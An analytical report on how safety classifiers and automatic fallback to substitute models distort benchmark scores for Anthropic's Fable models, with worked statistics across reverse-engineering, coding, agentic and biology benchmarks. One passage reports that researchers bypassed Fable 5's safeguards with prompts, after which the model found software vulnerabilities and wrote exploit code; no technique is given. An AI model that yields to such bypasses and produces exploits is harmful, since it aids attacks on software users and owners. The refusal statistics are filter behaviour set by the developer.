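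SRE Bench shows the largest effect. It tests software reverse engineering, which means working out what a program does from its compiled form, without the source code. Security analysts do this to study malicious software and look for flaws in commercial products. According to Vals AI's *SRE Bench* (2026), experts wrote 19 programs for the test so that no model could have seen them in training. They compiled the programs in different ways to make 262 versions, many with protections that resist analysis. Each version comes with six questions or exercises, and a model solves the version only if it completes all six. The paired scores treat each version as one task.

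Vals AI reported that a fallback model took part in 195 of the 262 tasks, or 74.43%. On 262 tasks, a score of 22.90% means 60 solved tasks, and 10.69% means 28.

| Who worked on the task | Tasks | Solved | Share solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 alone | 67 | 28 | 42% |
| Fable 5.1 with a substitute | 195 | 32 | 16% |
| All tasks | 262 | 60 | 23% |

Fable 5.1's 42% covers only the 67 tasks that its filters allowed it to finish alone, so it can't be compared directly with other models' results. DAPLab's *SRE-Bench*, from the Columbia University group that helped develop the test, reports that the best of five leading models fully solved 31.5% of all 262 tasks.

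Which tasks Anthropic's filters let through matters because the tasks differ so much in difficulty. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol solved 66% of the tasks built on network protocols, 44% of those on file formats, 8% of those on malware and none of those on games. Fable 5.1 had an easy set of tasks if the filters blocked malware and let network protocols through, but a hard one if they let many games through. Vals AI does not break the 195 assisted tasks down by type in its launch note.

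Task length is another reason to expect an uneven selection. A model working as an agent sends a new request after each step, and each request can trigger the classifier. In one set of runs published by Vals AI, an agent needed 41 steps to solve an unprotected network program. It took 456 steps on a protected file-format program and completed only four of the six exercises. If every step had an independent 1% chance of triggering the classifier, the short task would trigger it about a third of the time and the long one about 99% of the time. These figures are only illustrative, because real triggers depend on what the request contains. But they show how a classifier can leave mostly short tasks untouched, and short tasks are often easier.

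Based on the counts alone, Fable 5.1's score with the filters off could be anywhere between 10.7% and 85.1%. It solved 28 tasks by itself, and it could have solved anywhere from none to all of the 195 others without help.

The 16% also doesn't measure the substitutes' ability. Working alone, Opus 5 solved 38% of the network-protocol tasks, 6% of the file-format tasks, and none of the malware or game tasks, so its score on any 195 tasks would depend heavily on how many came from each category. Fable 5.1 may also have partly completed some of the 195 tasks before a filter triggered.

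The lower score, 10.69%, is closer to what a customer could experience, though it is probably a little too low. Vals AI calculated it by counting every task in which a substitute model took part as a failure. A customer with no fallback might have one request refused and still complete the task, for example if the agent's software tried a different command, so the number of tasks solved without fallback could exceed 28.

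Vals AI ran each of Terminal-Bench 2.1's 89 tasks three times, for 267 attempts. A substitute model took part in 23 of them, and 16 of those succeeded (70%). Fable 5.1 worked alone on the other 244 and completed 211 (86%). The assisted attempts again did worse, perhaps because the filters were triggered more often on harder tasks or because the substitutes were weaker. With only 23 assisted attempts, the difference could also be due to chance.

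Vals AI's ranking table does not seem to follow one rule. It uses the blended scores for SRE Bench, where Fable 5.1's 22.90% placed tenth of 37 models, and for Legal Research Bench, where its 55.29% placed fourth of 94. But the table also lists a score of 5.83%, in fifth place of seven, which matches the lower of the two results on Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark. The two Harvey results are very close, but on SRE Bench, using the lower result would have cut the ranked score by more than half.

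### Artificial Analysis and its blended score

Artificial Analysis tested Fable 5 before its public release, in cooperation with Anthropic, and also used Opus 4.8 as the fallback. Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Fable 5 a score of 64.9 on its Intelligence Index, which then combined ten tests. That was the highest score of any model, about 3.5 points above Opus 4.8 and nearly five above GPT-5.5, the best model from another company.

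Artificial Analysis recorded fallback on about 8% of tasks across the index. Most were science questions in GPQA, AA-Omniscience (the company's knowledge test) and Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult expert questions from many fields. The rate was 9% on both AA-Omniscience and Humanity's Last Exam, but only 2% on GDPval-AA, a set of office and professional tasks.

Vals AI provides two scores, from which readers can estimate the refusal rate. Artificial Analysis published the refusal rate but only one score, so readers have to estimate the other. On Humanity's Last Exam, Fable 5 had a blended score of 53%, with Opus 4.8 answering the 9% of questions that Fable 5 refused. Counting the refused questions as failures would put Fable 5's score between 44% and 53%, depending on how many Opus 4.8 got right. Opus 4.8 scored below 46% on the whole exam. If it did about as well on the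 refused questions, it contributed roughly four points, and Fable 5 would have scored about 49% without it.

Fable 5 would then still have ranked above Opus 4.8. Under the same assumption, its score on the questions it answered is about 54%, so it could have refused around 14% of the exam before falling behind. The exam is hard enough to leave a wide gap between the two models. On GPQA Diamond they were almost level, so a refusal rate of one or two percent would have been enough to put Fable 5 behind.

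Fable 5's position on the whole index is less secure. As a rough guide, if the refused tasks made up 8% of the index's weight and Opus 4.8 earned about 61% of the marks on them, in line with its overall score, counting them as failures would lower Fable 5's score by about five points, to near 60. That would put it roughly level with GPT-5.5 and below Opus 4.8. Fable 5's first place in June may therefore have depended on the fallback to Opus 4.8.

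The estimate is rough because the 8% is a share of tasks, while the index gives each test a fixed weight. AA-Omniscience had 6,000 questions at the time and one of the coding tests had 44 tasks, so a refusal on that coding test could lower the index far more than a refusal on AA-Omniscience. Without refusal rates for all ten tests, it is unclear whether the true loss is smaller or larger than five points.

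Fallback also makes AA-Omniscience scores harder to interpret, because the net score penalises wrong answers but not unanswered questions. Without fallback, Fable 5's refusals would probably have counted as unanswered. With it, Opus 4.8's answers to those questions could raise or lower Fable 5's score. About a tenth of the evidence on whether Fable 5 guesses too readily therefore came from Opus 4.8.

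The company generally judges that blocked questions have no material effect on scores. For Fable 5, that is reasonable only with fallback on. Without it, the model could have lost five points, which was as large as its lead over its nearest rival from another company.

### The same index in September and November

When Anthropic released Fable 5.1, Artificial Analysis tested it with Anthropic's default fallback, which sends each refused request to either Opus 4.8 or Opus 5. Fable 5.1 scored 66, three points above Opus 5 and four above Fable 5. Artificial Analysis reported that the two Opus models produced about 4% of the output tokens.

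The June figure is a share of tasks and the September figure is a share of text, so comparing them doesn't show that the refusal rate halved from 8%. A science question may need a short answer, while a long office task can produce thousands of lines. If a model refuses mainly short questions, the substitute's share of the text will be much smaller than its share of the tasks. The substitute's share of the text can also be low if it takes over late in a long task and finishes the job.

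The scores are also difficult to compare over time. Fable 5 scored 64.9 in June but 62 in the September comparison, because Artificial Analysis had replaced some of the tests. Its score on Humanity's Last Exam rose from 53% to 55.5%. In August, Artificial Analysis replaced the AI model that grades the exam, and Anthropic relaxed the biology filter. The new grader could explain the rise even if Fable 5 hadn't changed, but the relaxed filter could explain it only if Artificial Analysis ran the exam again.

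Later changes removed some of the tests on which fallback had been most common. Artificial Analysis dropped GPQA Diamond from the index in September. In October it replaced Humanity's Last Exam with HLE-Diamond, a cleaned-up set of 1,000 questions. It also added Terminal-Bench-Science, in which 19 of the 70 tasks come from the life sciences. That test makes up 15% of the index, so its life-science tasks make up about 4%. If a model's filters blocked all 19 and no fallback model answered, it could lose up to about four points on the index, enough to change the order among closely matched models.

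Artificial Analysis now includes "Default Fallback" in the name of each version on its page for the Fable 5.1 family, so readers can see that another model may have supplied some of the answers. The label needs a fallback rate beside it, because it is the same whether the other model handled 1% of the tasks or 40%.

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra ranked second on the index in November. The company's short summary of that result includes the model's rank and cost per task but not its refusal rate. Without that rate, it is harder to compare developers, because OpenAI and Anthropic handle blocked requests differently. If Artificial Analysis lets a substitute model answer for a Claude model but scores a blocked request to an OpenAI model as zero, two models with the same ability and refusal rate will score differently. A refusal rate for each model would show whether the difference is large enough to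 matter.

Vals AI has not written its June and September practice into its general rules. As of mid-November 2026, its *Methodology* covers test design, private data, cost and error bars, but has no rule for refusals or fallback. It distinguishes tests of models from tests of products built on them. For tests of models, Vals AI promises a fixed setup, so that differences in scores reflect the model. A run in which Opus 4.8 answers two-fifths of the questions looks more like a test of a product, but Vals AI lists the result in its ranking of models.

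### A test that ARC Prize did not run

A safety policy can also keep a model off a leaderboard altogether. The ARC Prize Foundation runs ARC-AGI, a series of abstract reasoning tests whose puzzles have little to do with biology or hacking. The obstacle to testing Fable 5 in June was a data retention rule, not filters. Anthropic required all users of the model to let the company keep their prompts and the model's outputs for 30 days, as a defence against misuse.

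ARC Prize keeps some of its puzzles private so that developers cannot train on them. Testing a commercial model requires sending those puzzles to the developer's servers, so ARC Prize requires every provider to agree to retain no data. It declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 under Anthropic's terms, and said it would publish results if it could test the model without handing over the puzzles.

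The missing ARC Prize result was at least easy to interpret, unlike the 55.56% on GPQA Diamond, which looks like a low score to someone who has not read the notes. But the missing result still affected the ranking, since only a model that ARC Prize had tested could take first place.

In September, Anthropic introduced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards for business customers. Constellation Research's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1 launch addresses price and data retention* describes it as giving them the same privacy as if Anthropic retained no data. The arrangement may have removed ARC Prize's objection. ARC Prize's *Results* includes Claude Fable 5.2 from November 9, with 93.8% on ARC-AGI-2, the second test in the series. GPT-6.2 followed on November 17 with 95.8%.

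## One model tested before and after a new cybersecurity filter

Fable 5 was withdrawn in June 2026, and Anthropic brought it back on July 1 with an extra cybersecurity classifier and, as far as is known, no change to the model itself. Mercor, a company that recruits professionals to write tests for AI models, ran Fable 5 on two of its benchmarks at launch and again after the return. The two runs form a natural experiment that makes it possible to separate the model's ability from the effect of its filters.

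### The withdrawal and the return

After the June 9 release, researchers at Amazon found a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards with prompts. The model then identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. On June 12, after learning of their report, the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using the model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone.

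The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic had meanwhile trained a classifier to block the technique in the Amazon report, and says it does so in over 99% of cases. It also warned that the classifier would flag harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

Some of these false alarms are deliberate. Anthropic sets its cybersecurity classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, and it calls this band of requests a safety margin. A user who gets slightly past the filter then usually reaches only harmless material. Anthropic made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

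At least one other safeguard changed between Mercor's two tests. According to launch terms quoted by Willison (2026), a software developer who blogs about AI, Anthropic weakened Fable 5's answers to requests about building advanced AI models. It did this without telling the user, by methods such as altering the prompt, and estimated that about 0.03% of traffic was affected. On June 11, Willison quoted an apology from Anthropic, which had decided to send such requests visibly to Opus 4.8 instead. A change this small is unlikely to have moved a general coding score by even a point.

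Users also suspected a wider decline. *Fable's Return and Fallout*, a DeepLearning.AI article, reports that within days of Fable's return, users complained about restricted coding and blocked questions in basic biology. The biology complaints are weak evidence of a change because Anthropic had blocked almost all biology requests from the start.

### Ten points lost on one benchmark and almost none on the other

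*APEX-SWE* (Kottamasu, Mahapatra and colleagues, 2026) tests software engineering with 100 integration tasks and 100 observability tasks. In an integration task, a model connects several services into a working system. In an observability task, it finds and repairs a fault using logs and other records from running software. A model attempts each task three times, and its score is the average success rate.

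APEX-Agents covers office work in investment banking, management consulting and corporate law. According to Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed*, almost the entire loss was in observability.

| Test | June | July | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| APEX-SWE, integration | 61.33% | 59.33% | −2.0 |
| APEX-SWE, observability | 69.67% | 50.33% | −19.3 |
| APEX-SWE, overall | 65.5% | 54.8% | −10.7 |
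| APEX-Agents | 43.6% | 43.3% | −0.3 |

The overall June figure is the average of the two task types, and Mercor rounds the loss to roughly 10 points. With 300 attempts at each type, Fable 5 went from 209 successes to 151 on observability and from 184 to 178 on integration. Observability accounts for 58 of the 64 lost successes.

The drop on observability is unlikely to be due to chance. If all 300 attempts were independent, the difference between two such scores would have a standard error of about 4 points. But attempts at the same task tend to succeed or fail together, and treating each task as a single observation raises the standard error to about 7 points. The drop is nearly three times that. The two-point drop on integration could easily be noise.

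The size of the effect is still uncertain with three attempts per task. Kottamasu and colleagues found that an earlier model, Opus 4.6, solved 31.7% of observability tasks on an average run but 39% at least once in three runs, so the same model can pass a task on one run and fail it on the next. The filter could plausibly have lowered the observability score by several points more or less than the 19 points measured.

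APEX-Agents works as a control because scores on its office tasks would probably have fallen too if Anthropic had weakened Fable 5 itself, for example to save on computing. *APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of 480 tasks with eight attempts at each, which gave the leading models in the study 95% confidence intervals of about 3 points either way. It advises caution about any difference under one point, because the AI judge that grades the answers sometimes makes mistakes. A change of 0.3 points is well within both limits.

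Two other measures are consistent with this. Fable 5 met 59.2% of the grading criteria both times, and it used slightly fewer steps and about 6% fewer tokens in July. Mercor also reports that Fable 5 "solved" 243 of the 480 tasks in July and 246 in June. Those counts are about 51% of the tasks, so the 43% scores can't be based on them. The counts may include tasks that the model solved on only some of its attempts.

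Most likely, Fable 5 remained as capable but became less usable for debugging. A company that used it to diagnose faults could have seen its success rate drop from about 70% to 50%, even though the company had changed nothing and the model's name was the same. A customer who used it for legal or financial work would hardly have noticed. Any quoted APEX-SWE score for Fable 5 therefore needs a test date.

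### Why the loss fell on debugging

Anthropic set out to stop the model from finding weaknesses in existing code, and an observability task looks much like that. Each task comes from a real fault in an open-source project. The model gets a summary of a user's complaint but no failing test to show where the fault lies. It has to search hundreds of lines of logs, read the developers' discussions and trace the cause through the code. In the successful attempts that Kottamasu and colleagues examined, models read 11 files on average before trying a repair. When a model searches unfamiliar code for the cause of a failure, a classifier may have trouble distinguishing a user who wants to repair the fault from one who wants to exploit it.

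In integration tasks, the model mostly writes new code. Scores on these tasks barely moved, even though many involve passwords, access tokens and permission rules, which might seem more likely than an ordinary bug to trigger a cybersecurity filter. This suggests that the classifier responded more to the search for flaws than to security vocabulary.

Task length may have mattered on SRE Bench, but it probably matters less here. Integration attempts averaged 54 steps across the eleven models in the original study, and Fable 5's score on them barely fell. Mercor suggests that the returned model struggles more with diagnosis than with construction. The scores fit that interpretation, but a record of which requests the classifier blocked would be better evidence.

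### Why Fable 5 still came first

Fable 5 still led APEX-SWE in July, 9.5 points above Opus 4.8 (45.3%) and 11.2 above Claude Sonnet 5 (43.6%). It began with a lead of about 20 points over Opus 4.8, so it stayed ahead even after losing about half of that lead.

Fallback also protected Fable 5's position. Mercor describes blocked requests going to Opus 4.8, which implies that it ran the test with fallback on. If so, the score combines results from both models. Because Opus 4.8 was also the closest rival that Mercor names, Fable 5 could have fallen clearly behind it only if switching models during a task itself lowered the score.

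Mercor does not publish how many attempts went to the substitute, Opus 4.8, but the scores allow an estimate. Suppose Fable 5 would have solved 69.67% of the observability attempts that the new filter diverted, matching its June rate. The loss of 58 successes then depends on how many of those attempts Opus 4.8 solved.

| Opus 4.8's assumed success rate on diverted attempts | Observability attempts diverted | Observability score, diverted attempts as failures | APEX-SWE score, diverted attempts as failures |
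|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | about 117 of 300 | 43% | 51% |
| 30% | about 146 of 300 | 36% | 48% |
| 40% | about 195 of 300 | 24% | 42% |

With diverted attempts counted as failures, Fable 5 would fall below Opus 4.8's 45.3% if Opus 4.8 had solved more than about 35% of those attempts. Opus 4.6 scored 31.7% on observability and 40.5% overall. If Opus 4.8's overall improvement of nearly five points was even across the two task types, it would score 36% or 37% on observability, close to that threshold. The two models would therefore have been almost level, and either could have come first.

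If Mercor ran the test without fallback, the 54.8% already counts refusals as failures, and Fable 5 kept first place despite them. In that case, the filter would have stopped about 28% of the observability attempts.

Other leaderboards can't show whether the new filter changed their rankings unless they include the June version too. *Claude Fable 5 takes top spot on Senior SWE-Bench* (Ehrenberg, 2026), published on July 7, reports results for another coding benchmark. Fable 5 led with 29.1% on the main measure, which also counts code quality. On the basic measure of whether the code worked, it scored 46.5% and trailed OpenAI's GPT-5.5 by about 10 points. That gap is about as large as Fable 5's loss on APEX-SWE, but how much of it came from the filter can't be determined without a June score.

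### BridgeBench and its zero for every fallback

Fable 5's debugging score on BridgeBench, a coding benchmark from BridgeMind, reportedly fell much more steeply, from 86.2 in June to 25.9 after the return. Every task that went to Opus 4.8 received a score of zero.

This scoring rule explains much of the contrast with Mercor. If Fable 5 did as well as before on the tasks it was allowed to finish, fallback accounts for the roughly 70% drop in its debugging score, from 86.2 to 25.9. On APEX-SWE, an estimated 39% to 65% of observability attempts were diverted. The filter may therefore have blocked Fable 5 at fairly similar rates on the two benchmarks, with very different effects on the reported scores.

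However, the mean of 25.9 doesn't fit with another reported detail, that only three of the 12 debugging tasks reached Fable 5. If the other nine scored zero and all 12 counted equally, the mean could be at most 25, because the scale ends at 100.

The category may contain more than those 12 tasks, or BridgeMind may weight tasks unequally or award bonus points. Aigazine, a news site, described an earlier version of BridgeBench with 130 tasks in six categories, an average of almost 22 per category, so a larger category is plausible but unconfirmed. Until the scoring is clear, the 25.9 is better read as a sign of heavy blocking than as a precise measurement.

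BridgeMind had drawn a strong conclusion from a weak comparison before. In April 2026 it claimed that Anthropic had secretly degraded Opus 4.6, because the model's accuracy on a BridgeBench test of how often models make up information had fallen from 83.3% to 68.3%. As Okoth (2026) reports in *Viral BridgeBench Post Claims Claude Opus 4.6 Was 'Nerfed'*, the computer scientist Paul Calcraft pointed out that the first score came from six tasks and the second from 30. On the six tasks in both tests, the score had fallen only from 87.6% to 85.4%, mostly because of a single fabrication. BridgeMind had not repeated the runs.

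The July claim is more credible because Anthropic had announced a filter that would affect debugging, and Mercor found a large loss on the same kind of work. But if BridgeMind changed the set of tasks between June and July, the new tasks would account for part of the 60-point fall.

### Later changes to the filters

Anthropic has since loosened both the biology and the cybersecurity filters. For the August biology update, it rewrote the rules for what the classifier blocks, with advice from internal and external experts on which harmless uses to exempt. It then produced new training data from those rules and retrained the classifier. Fable 5's biology scores could therefore rise without any change to the underlying model.

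Anthropic changed the cybersecurity filter when it released Fable 5.1 on September 1. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, users of Claude Code can expect about 60% fewer interventions per session than under Fable 5's previous safeguards. Part of the reduction comes from a policy change that lets the model look for software vulnerabilities, the activity that led to the June withdrawal, but not write code to exploit them. The 60% figure therefore doesn't measure how much better the classifier has become at telling harmless requests from harmful ones.

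Fable 5.1 still passes requests to a substitute model when they involve penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses), writing exploits, or searching compiled programs for vulnerabilities. The restriction on searching compiled programs helps explain why a substitute took part in about three-quarters of the reverse-engineering tasks that Vals AI gave Fable 5.1.

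The new policy also showed up in an early outside test. *Agents on Rails* (Kryukov and Petrov, 2026) tested Fable 5.1 on programming tasks in Ruby on Rails, a framework for building websites, and remarked that "it does security work now". Fable 5.1 succeeded in 58 of 63 runs, as many as Opus 5.

Anthropic changed the model and the filter together, so these gains can't be separated from the new model's abilities as neatly as in July. In Anthropic's own launch results for AutomationBench, a test of business workflows, Fable 5 scored 17.1%, below GPT-5.6 Sol (19.6%) and Opus 5 (26.9%), while Fable 5.1 came first with 31.4%. But Anthropic gave Fable 5 zero on every task in which a safeguard intervened, whereas a substitute finished such tasks for Fable 5.1. The 14-point improvement therefore combines the effects of a new model, a looser filter and a more generous scoring rule. If safeguards had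 stopped Fable 5 on 13% of the tasks, that alone could explain why it ranked below GPT-5.6 Sol.

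## Long tasks that a second model finishes

An exam question usually takes one request to a model, but a debugging job or a data analysis can take dozens, and a safety filter can block any of them. *Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han et al., 2026) describes the loop that most agents share. A program called a harness sends the model the task, carries out the command the model returns, adds the output to the conversation and sends the longer conversation back. If the filter blocks a request, the task may end there, or a weaker model may take over partway through.

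### How a small chance per step adds up

Suppose the filter has the same chance *p* of refusing at every step, and the steps are independent, so that a refusal at one step is no more or less likely because of what happened at another. The chance that one step gets through is 1 − *p*, and the chance that all *n* steps get through is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of at least one refusal during the task is therefore

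1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

| Chance of refusal at each step | 10-step task | 23-step task | 100-step task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 2% | 10% |
| 1% | 10% | 21% | 63% |
| 5% | 40% | 69% | 99% |

The middle column shows a realistic task length. Mercor's *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (2026) reports that Fable 5 averages 22.6 steps on the office tasks in APEX-Agents. At that length, a 1% chance of a refusal per step affects about a fifth of tasks. The share was similar on Terminal-Bench, where 20.9% of Fable 5's trials hit a refusal and Opus 4.8 took over partway through (Digital Applied, 2026, citing Anthropic's technical report).

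If every refusal ends the task, a model can lose its lead quickly. Suppose one model succeeds on 90% of the tasks it is allowed to finish, while a rival succeeds on 78% and refuses nothing. If the stronger model has a 1% chance of refusal per step, it still leads on tasks of 14 steps but trails on tasks of 15.

The steps of a real task are not independent. The harness resends the conversation with each request, so a passage that triggers the filter can stay in every later request. A task also tends to stay on one subject. An agent analysing a virus's genome works on a restricted topic at nearly every step, while one formatting a budget never does.

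When refusals cluster in this way, they affect fewer tasks. In 100 tasks of 23 steps each, a 1% rate means about 23 refused steps. These would affect about 21 tasks if they were independent, 23 if no task had more than one, and one if they all fell in the same task. The formula gives a figure near the top of the possible range. A developer's refusal rate per request is a poor guide to how many tasks are affected unless the developer also reports how much refusals cluster.

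### A switch that only the log records

Claude Code falls back from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8 automatically. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* explains that it recorded the switch as a separate event in its log, not in the text of the answer. An evaluator who read only the answers would have credited all the work to Fable 5. Later turns may also go straight to Opus 4.8, so a single log event can mean that Opus 4.8 did everything from that point on.

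A block in Claude Code could also be obvious. The pseudonymous seconds0, who ran the MMLU test of Fable 5's filter, received an error message instead of an answer. seconds0 warned that when one agent directs several others, one such error can halt the whole session.

### Agents' Last Exam

Evaluators had to separate the two models' work in this way for Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long professional jobs. Sun and colleagues built it with more than 250 industry experts. Each task comes from a project that an expert had already completed, often over days or weeks. In one, the agent simulates how an injection mould fills and reports the pressures and cycle times. In another, it turns an orchestral recording into a printed score. The agent has up to five hours on a virtual computer, and a program then checks the files in its output folder. The agent passes only if it earns full credit.

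Many tasks also have a preliminary check that sets the score to zero if something essential is missing. On the music task, Opus 4.7 exported one of the three required files, but the graders could not confirm the other two, so it scored zero regardless of how accurate its notes were. On a task like this, a refusal just before the last export could lower the score as much as a refusal at the start.

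On the 152 public tasks, GPT-5.5 passed 24.0% in Codex, OpenAI's harness. In Claude Code, Fable 5 passed 22.0% and Opus 4.8 passed 15.8%. Fable 5's score includes tasks diverted to Opus 4.8. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, the pass rate was 17.6% on those tasks and 22.8% on the tasks Fable 5 did alone. The article compares the 22.8% with 23.8% for GPT-5.5, apparently on the same tasks.

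The article also reports that Fable 5 refused about 35% of tasks, which does not seem to fit these scores. If the blended score of 22.0% is the average of 22.8% and 17.6%, weighted by the number of tasks, then (22.8 − 22.0)/(22.8 − 17.6), or about 15%, of tasks were diverted. Diverting 35% would give a score of 21.0%.

The blended score and the split probably come from different sets of runs. If each task counts once, only one division of the 152 tasks reproduces both of Fable 5's percentages: 101 tasks that it did alone, with 23 passes, and 51 that went to Opus 4.8, with 9 passes. GPT-5.5's 23.8% also fits 24 passes out of 101. The diverted share would then be 33.6%, close to the reported 35%, and the overall pass rate would be 32 out of 152, or 21.1%.

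The published 22.0% is slightly higher, probably because Sun and colleagues ran some tasks more than once and averaged the results. On one group of 55 tasks, Fable 5's pass rate of 20.9% equals 11.5 passes, which is impossible with one run per task. Fable 5's two pass rates are also so close that a one-point change in the blended score changes the implied diverted share by 19 points. About a third is therefore a much better estimate of that share than 15%.

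| Tasks | Number | Passed by Fable 5, with fallback | Passed by GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 worked alone | 101 | 23 (22.8%) | 24 (23.8%) |
| Diverted to Opus 4.8 | 51 | 9 (17.6%) | 12 or 13 (about 24%) |
| All | 152 | 32 (21.1%) | 36 or 37 (24.0%) |

The counts in the table were reconstructed from the percentages. They suggest that Fable 5 lost a few tasks to refusals, but that refusals do not fully explain why GPT-5.5 came first. GPT-5.5 did about as well on the diverted tasks as on the rest, so the filter had not simply picked out the hard ones. If Fable 5 had been as close to GPT-5.5 on the diverted tasks as it was on the others, it would have passed about 12 of them instead of 9. Its total would have been 35, or 23.0%, still one or two tasks behind GPT-5.5.

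The two models were about level on these tasks. The gap between them is too small to be evidence of a real difference in ability, since each model's pass rate on the 101 tasks has a standard error of about 4 points. The result also doesn't support the article's general statement that Fable 5 ranked highest on the questions it answered itself.

The scoring rule would have made more difference to Fable 5's rank relative to Opus 4.8. If every diverted task counted as a failure, Fable 5 would have 23 passes out of 152 (15.1%), compared with 24 for Opus 4.8 working alone.

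The choice of harness complicates the comparison with GPT-5.5 even more than the refusals do. GPT-5.5 passed between 19.1% and 24.0% of tasks across five harnesses. The main results include Fable 5 only in Claude Code, where it passed 22.0%, more than GPT-5.5 did in three of its five harnesses. Opus 4.7 passed 13.2% of tasks in Claude Code but 20.4% in the Cursor harness. If moving to Cursor had helped Fable 5 even a third as much, Fable 5 would have come first.

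The models rank differently on the Remote Labor Index, another test of long projects, which measures how often an AI agent's work is at least as good as a human professional's. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Fable 5 met that standard on 15.8% of projects, Opus 4.8 on 8.3%, and GPT-5.5 on 6.3%.

Newer models have since done much better on Agents' Last Exam itself. Snorkel AI, one of the project's funders, ranked models on a version with 147 public tasks. In its archived leaderboard, *Agents' Last Exam*, Claude Opus 5.5 is first with a pass rate of 38.2%, ahead of GPT-6 Astra with 34.2%.

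### Which model earned the result

When a substitute answers an exam question, the whole answer usually comes from one model, but on a long task both models may have worked on the same file. In *Agentic AI Weekly* (2026), Berkeley RDI, a research centre that helps lead Agents' Last Exam, says an agent "is judged on the result, not the method". That suits a customer who only needs the finished file, but checking only the file doesn't show how much of a pass belongs to Fable 5.

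Dividing the credit by how many steps each model took or how much text it wrote would be misleading, because some decisions matter much more than others. Sun and colleagues used AI models to classify the failures of Opus 4.7. They attributed 30% to a wrong strategy and 25% to gaps in specialist knowledge, but only 8% to bugs in carrying out the work. The first model may settle the outcome by choosing the strategy before the switch, even if the substitute writes most of the output. The substitute may also abandon a good plan or fix a bad one.

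Running Opus 4.8 from the start on the 51 diverted tasks would help separate the two contributions. If it passed far fewer than nine, Fable 5's opening work probably helped, and if it passed far more, the handover probably did harm. Opus 4.8's 15.8% on the whole benchmark is close to the 17.6% on diverted tasks, but the two figures cover different sets of tasks, and nine passes are too few for a precise comparison.

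The timing of the switch also matters. If the chance of refusal is small and the same at every step, the first refusal is about equally likely to come anywhere in the task, so Fable 5 completes half of the steps before it on average. In biological data analysis, refusals seem to be less evenly spread.

### Biological analyses that stopped partway

LatchBio's *When it answers, Fable 5.1 is strong* covers 10,552 runs across the company's full set of benchmarks. Fable 5.1 refused every long-horizon task and nearly all the tasks on therapeutics and biosecurity. On the TxBench-PP benchmark, it answered only 7 of 100 tasks.

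LatchBio does not give scores with and without refusals. It considers a numerical comparison with Opus 5 "quite difficult" because Fable 5.1 attempted fewer problems and their difficulty differed. If refusals counted as errors, Fable 5.1 could score at most 7% on TxBench-PP. A score on only the answered tasks would be almost as uninformative. Even if all seven answers were correct, the true success rate could be as low as 59%. This assumes the seven tasks were a random sample, which the filter makes unlikely.

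The company's evidence that Fable 5.1 is strong therefore comes from individual tasks. One task was to count the structural variants, or large-scale changes to the genome, that a person carried. The data included many changes of under 50 base pairs, and the software's default cut-off was 20. Fable 5.1 applied the correct cut-off of 50, while Opus 5 did not. In another task, some samples came from the same subjects at different times. Opus 5 treated them as independent and got the wrong answer, but Fable 5.1 accounted for the repeated sampling.

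These examples show that Fable 5.1 can avoid some mistakes that Opus 5 makes. But LatchBio chose them to illustrate improvements, so they don't show how often Fable 5.1 did better or whether Opus 5 did better on other tasks.

On the biosecurity tests, most refusals came almost immediately, which suggests that the filter blocked the question itself. On the other benchmarks, most came after Fable 5.1 had started its analysis. The median such refusal came after about 1,900 tokens of output and four commands.

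In 40% of these mid-analysis refusals, Fable 5.1 had opened an .h5ad file, a type of file often used to store data on gene activity in individual cells. LatchBio infers that the model was looking at the raw data before it was blocked. If so, the question had already passed the filter, and something in the data or the analysis triggered the refusal. An evaluator who checked only whether the filter accepted the questions would have missed these cases.

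The refusals also clustered by subject, contrary to the independence assumption. Fable 5.1 almost always refused work on pathogens, and it refused some work on how human genetic variants affect drug response. It never refused tasks about model organisms such as zebrafish and mice, and seldom refused to write data-processing code.

The harness changed the refusal rate, but not in the same direction for every model. Fable 5.1 refused more often in Pi than in Claude Code on every benchmark that LatchBio tested, while Opus 5 refused less often in Pi on all the benchmarks outside biosecurity. An evaluator therefore cannot apply the same harness correction to both models.

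LatchBio recommends turning on a fallback model so that users do not lose their progress. A fallback model that takes over after four commands may still have most of the analysis to do.

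## One model released under two names, with and without filters

Outside evaluators can only estimate how Fable 5 would have done on the tasks its filters blocked. Anthropic can measure this because it also runs the model without those filters, under the name Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a report on its tests before the June release, describes the two as configurations of one model with the same weights, the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves. Fable 5 is the public version. At launch, only vetted partners that defend critical software could use Mythos 5. If both versions take the same test in the same way, any difference between their scores must come from the filters or from chance.

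### ProgramBench

The filters had their most extreme effect on *ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026), a coding benchmark of 200 tasks in which an agent must rebuild an existing program. The agent gets the program's user documentation and the program in compiled form, which a computer can run but people cannot easily read. It must write new source code that behaves the same way. The programs range from small command-line tools to the database SQLite and the video software FFmpeg. Hidden tests give both programs the same inputs and compare the results.

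Anthropic published no ProgramBench score for Fable 5 because its cybersecurity classifiers block that category of task. It reported that Mythos 5 passed 84–93% of the hidden tests and Opus 4.8 passed 79–88%, over one to five "episodes" of work with a budget of up to a million tokens each. The lower figure in each range is most likely the score after one episode, and the higher figure the score after five.

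The ranges therefore reflect the number of episodes allowed, not margins of error, and their overlap doesn't mean that the models are level. Given the same number of episodes, Mythos 5 leads by about five points at both ends. The amount of work allowed matters just as much, since Opus 4.8 with five episodes outscores Mythos 5 with one. In a separate experiment, a team of five Mythos 5 agents scored 7.9 points higher than a single agent.

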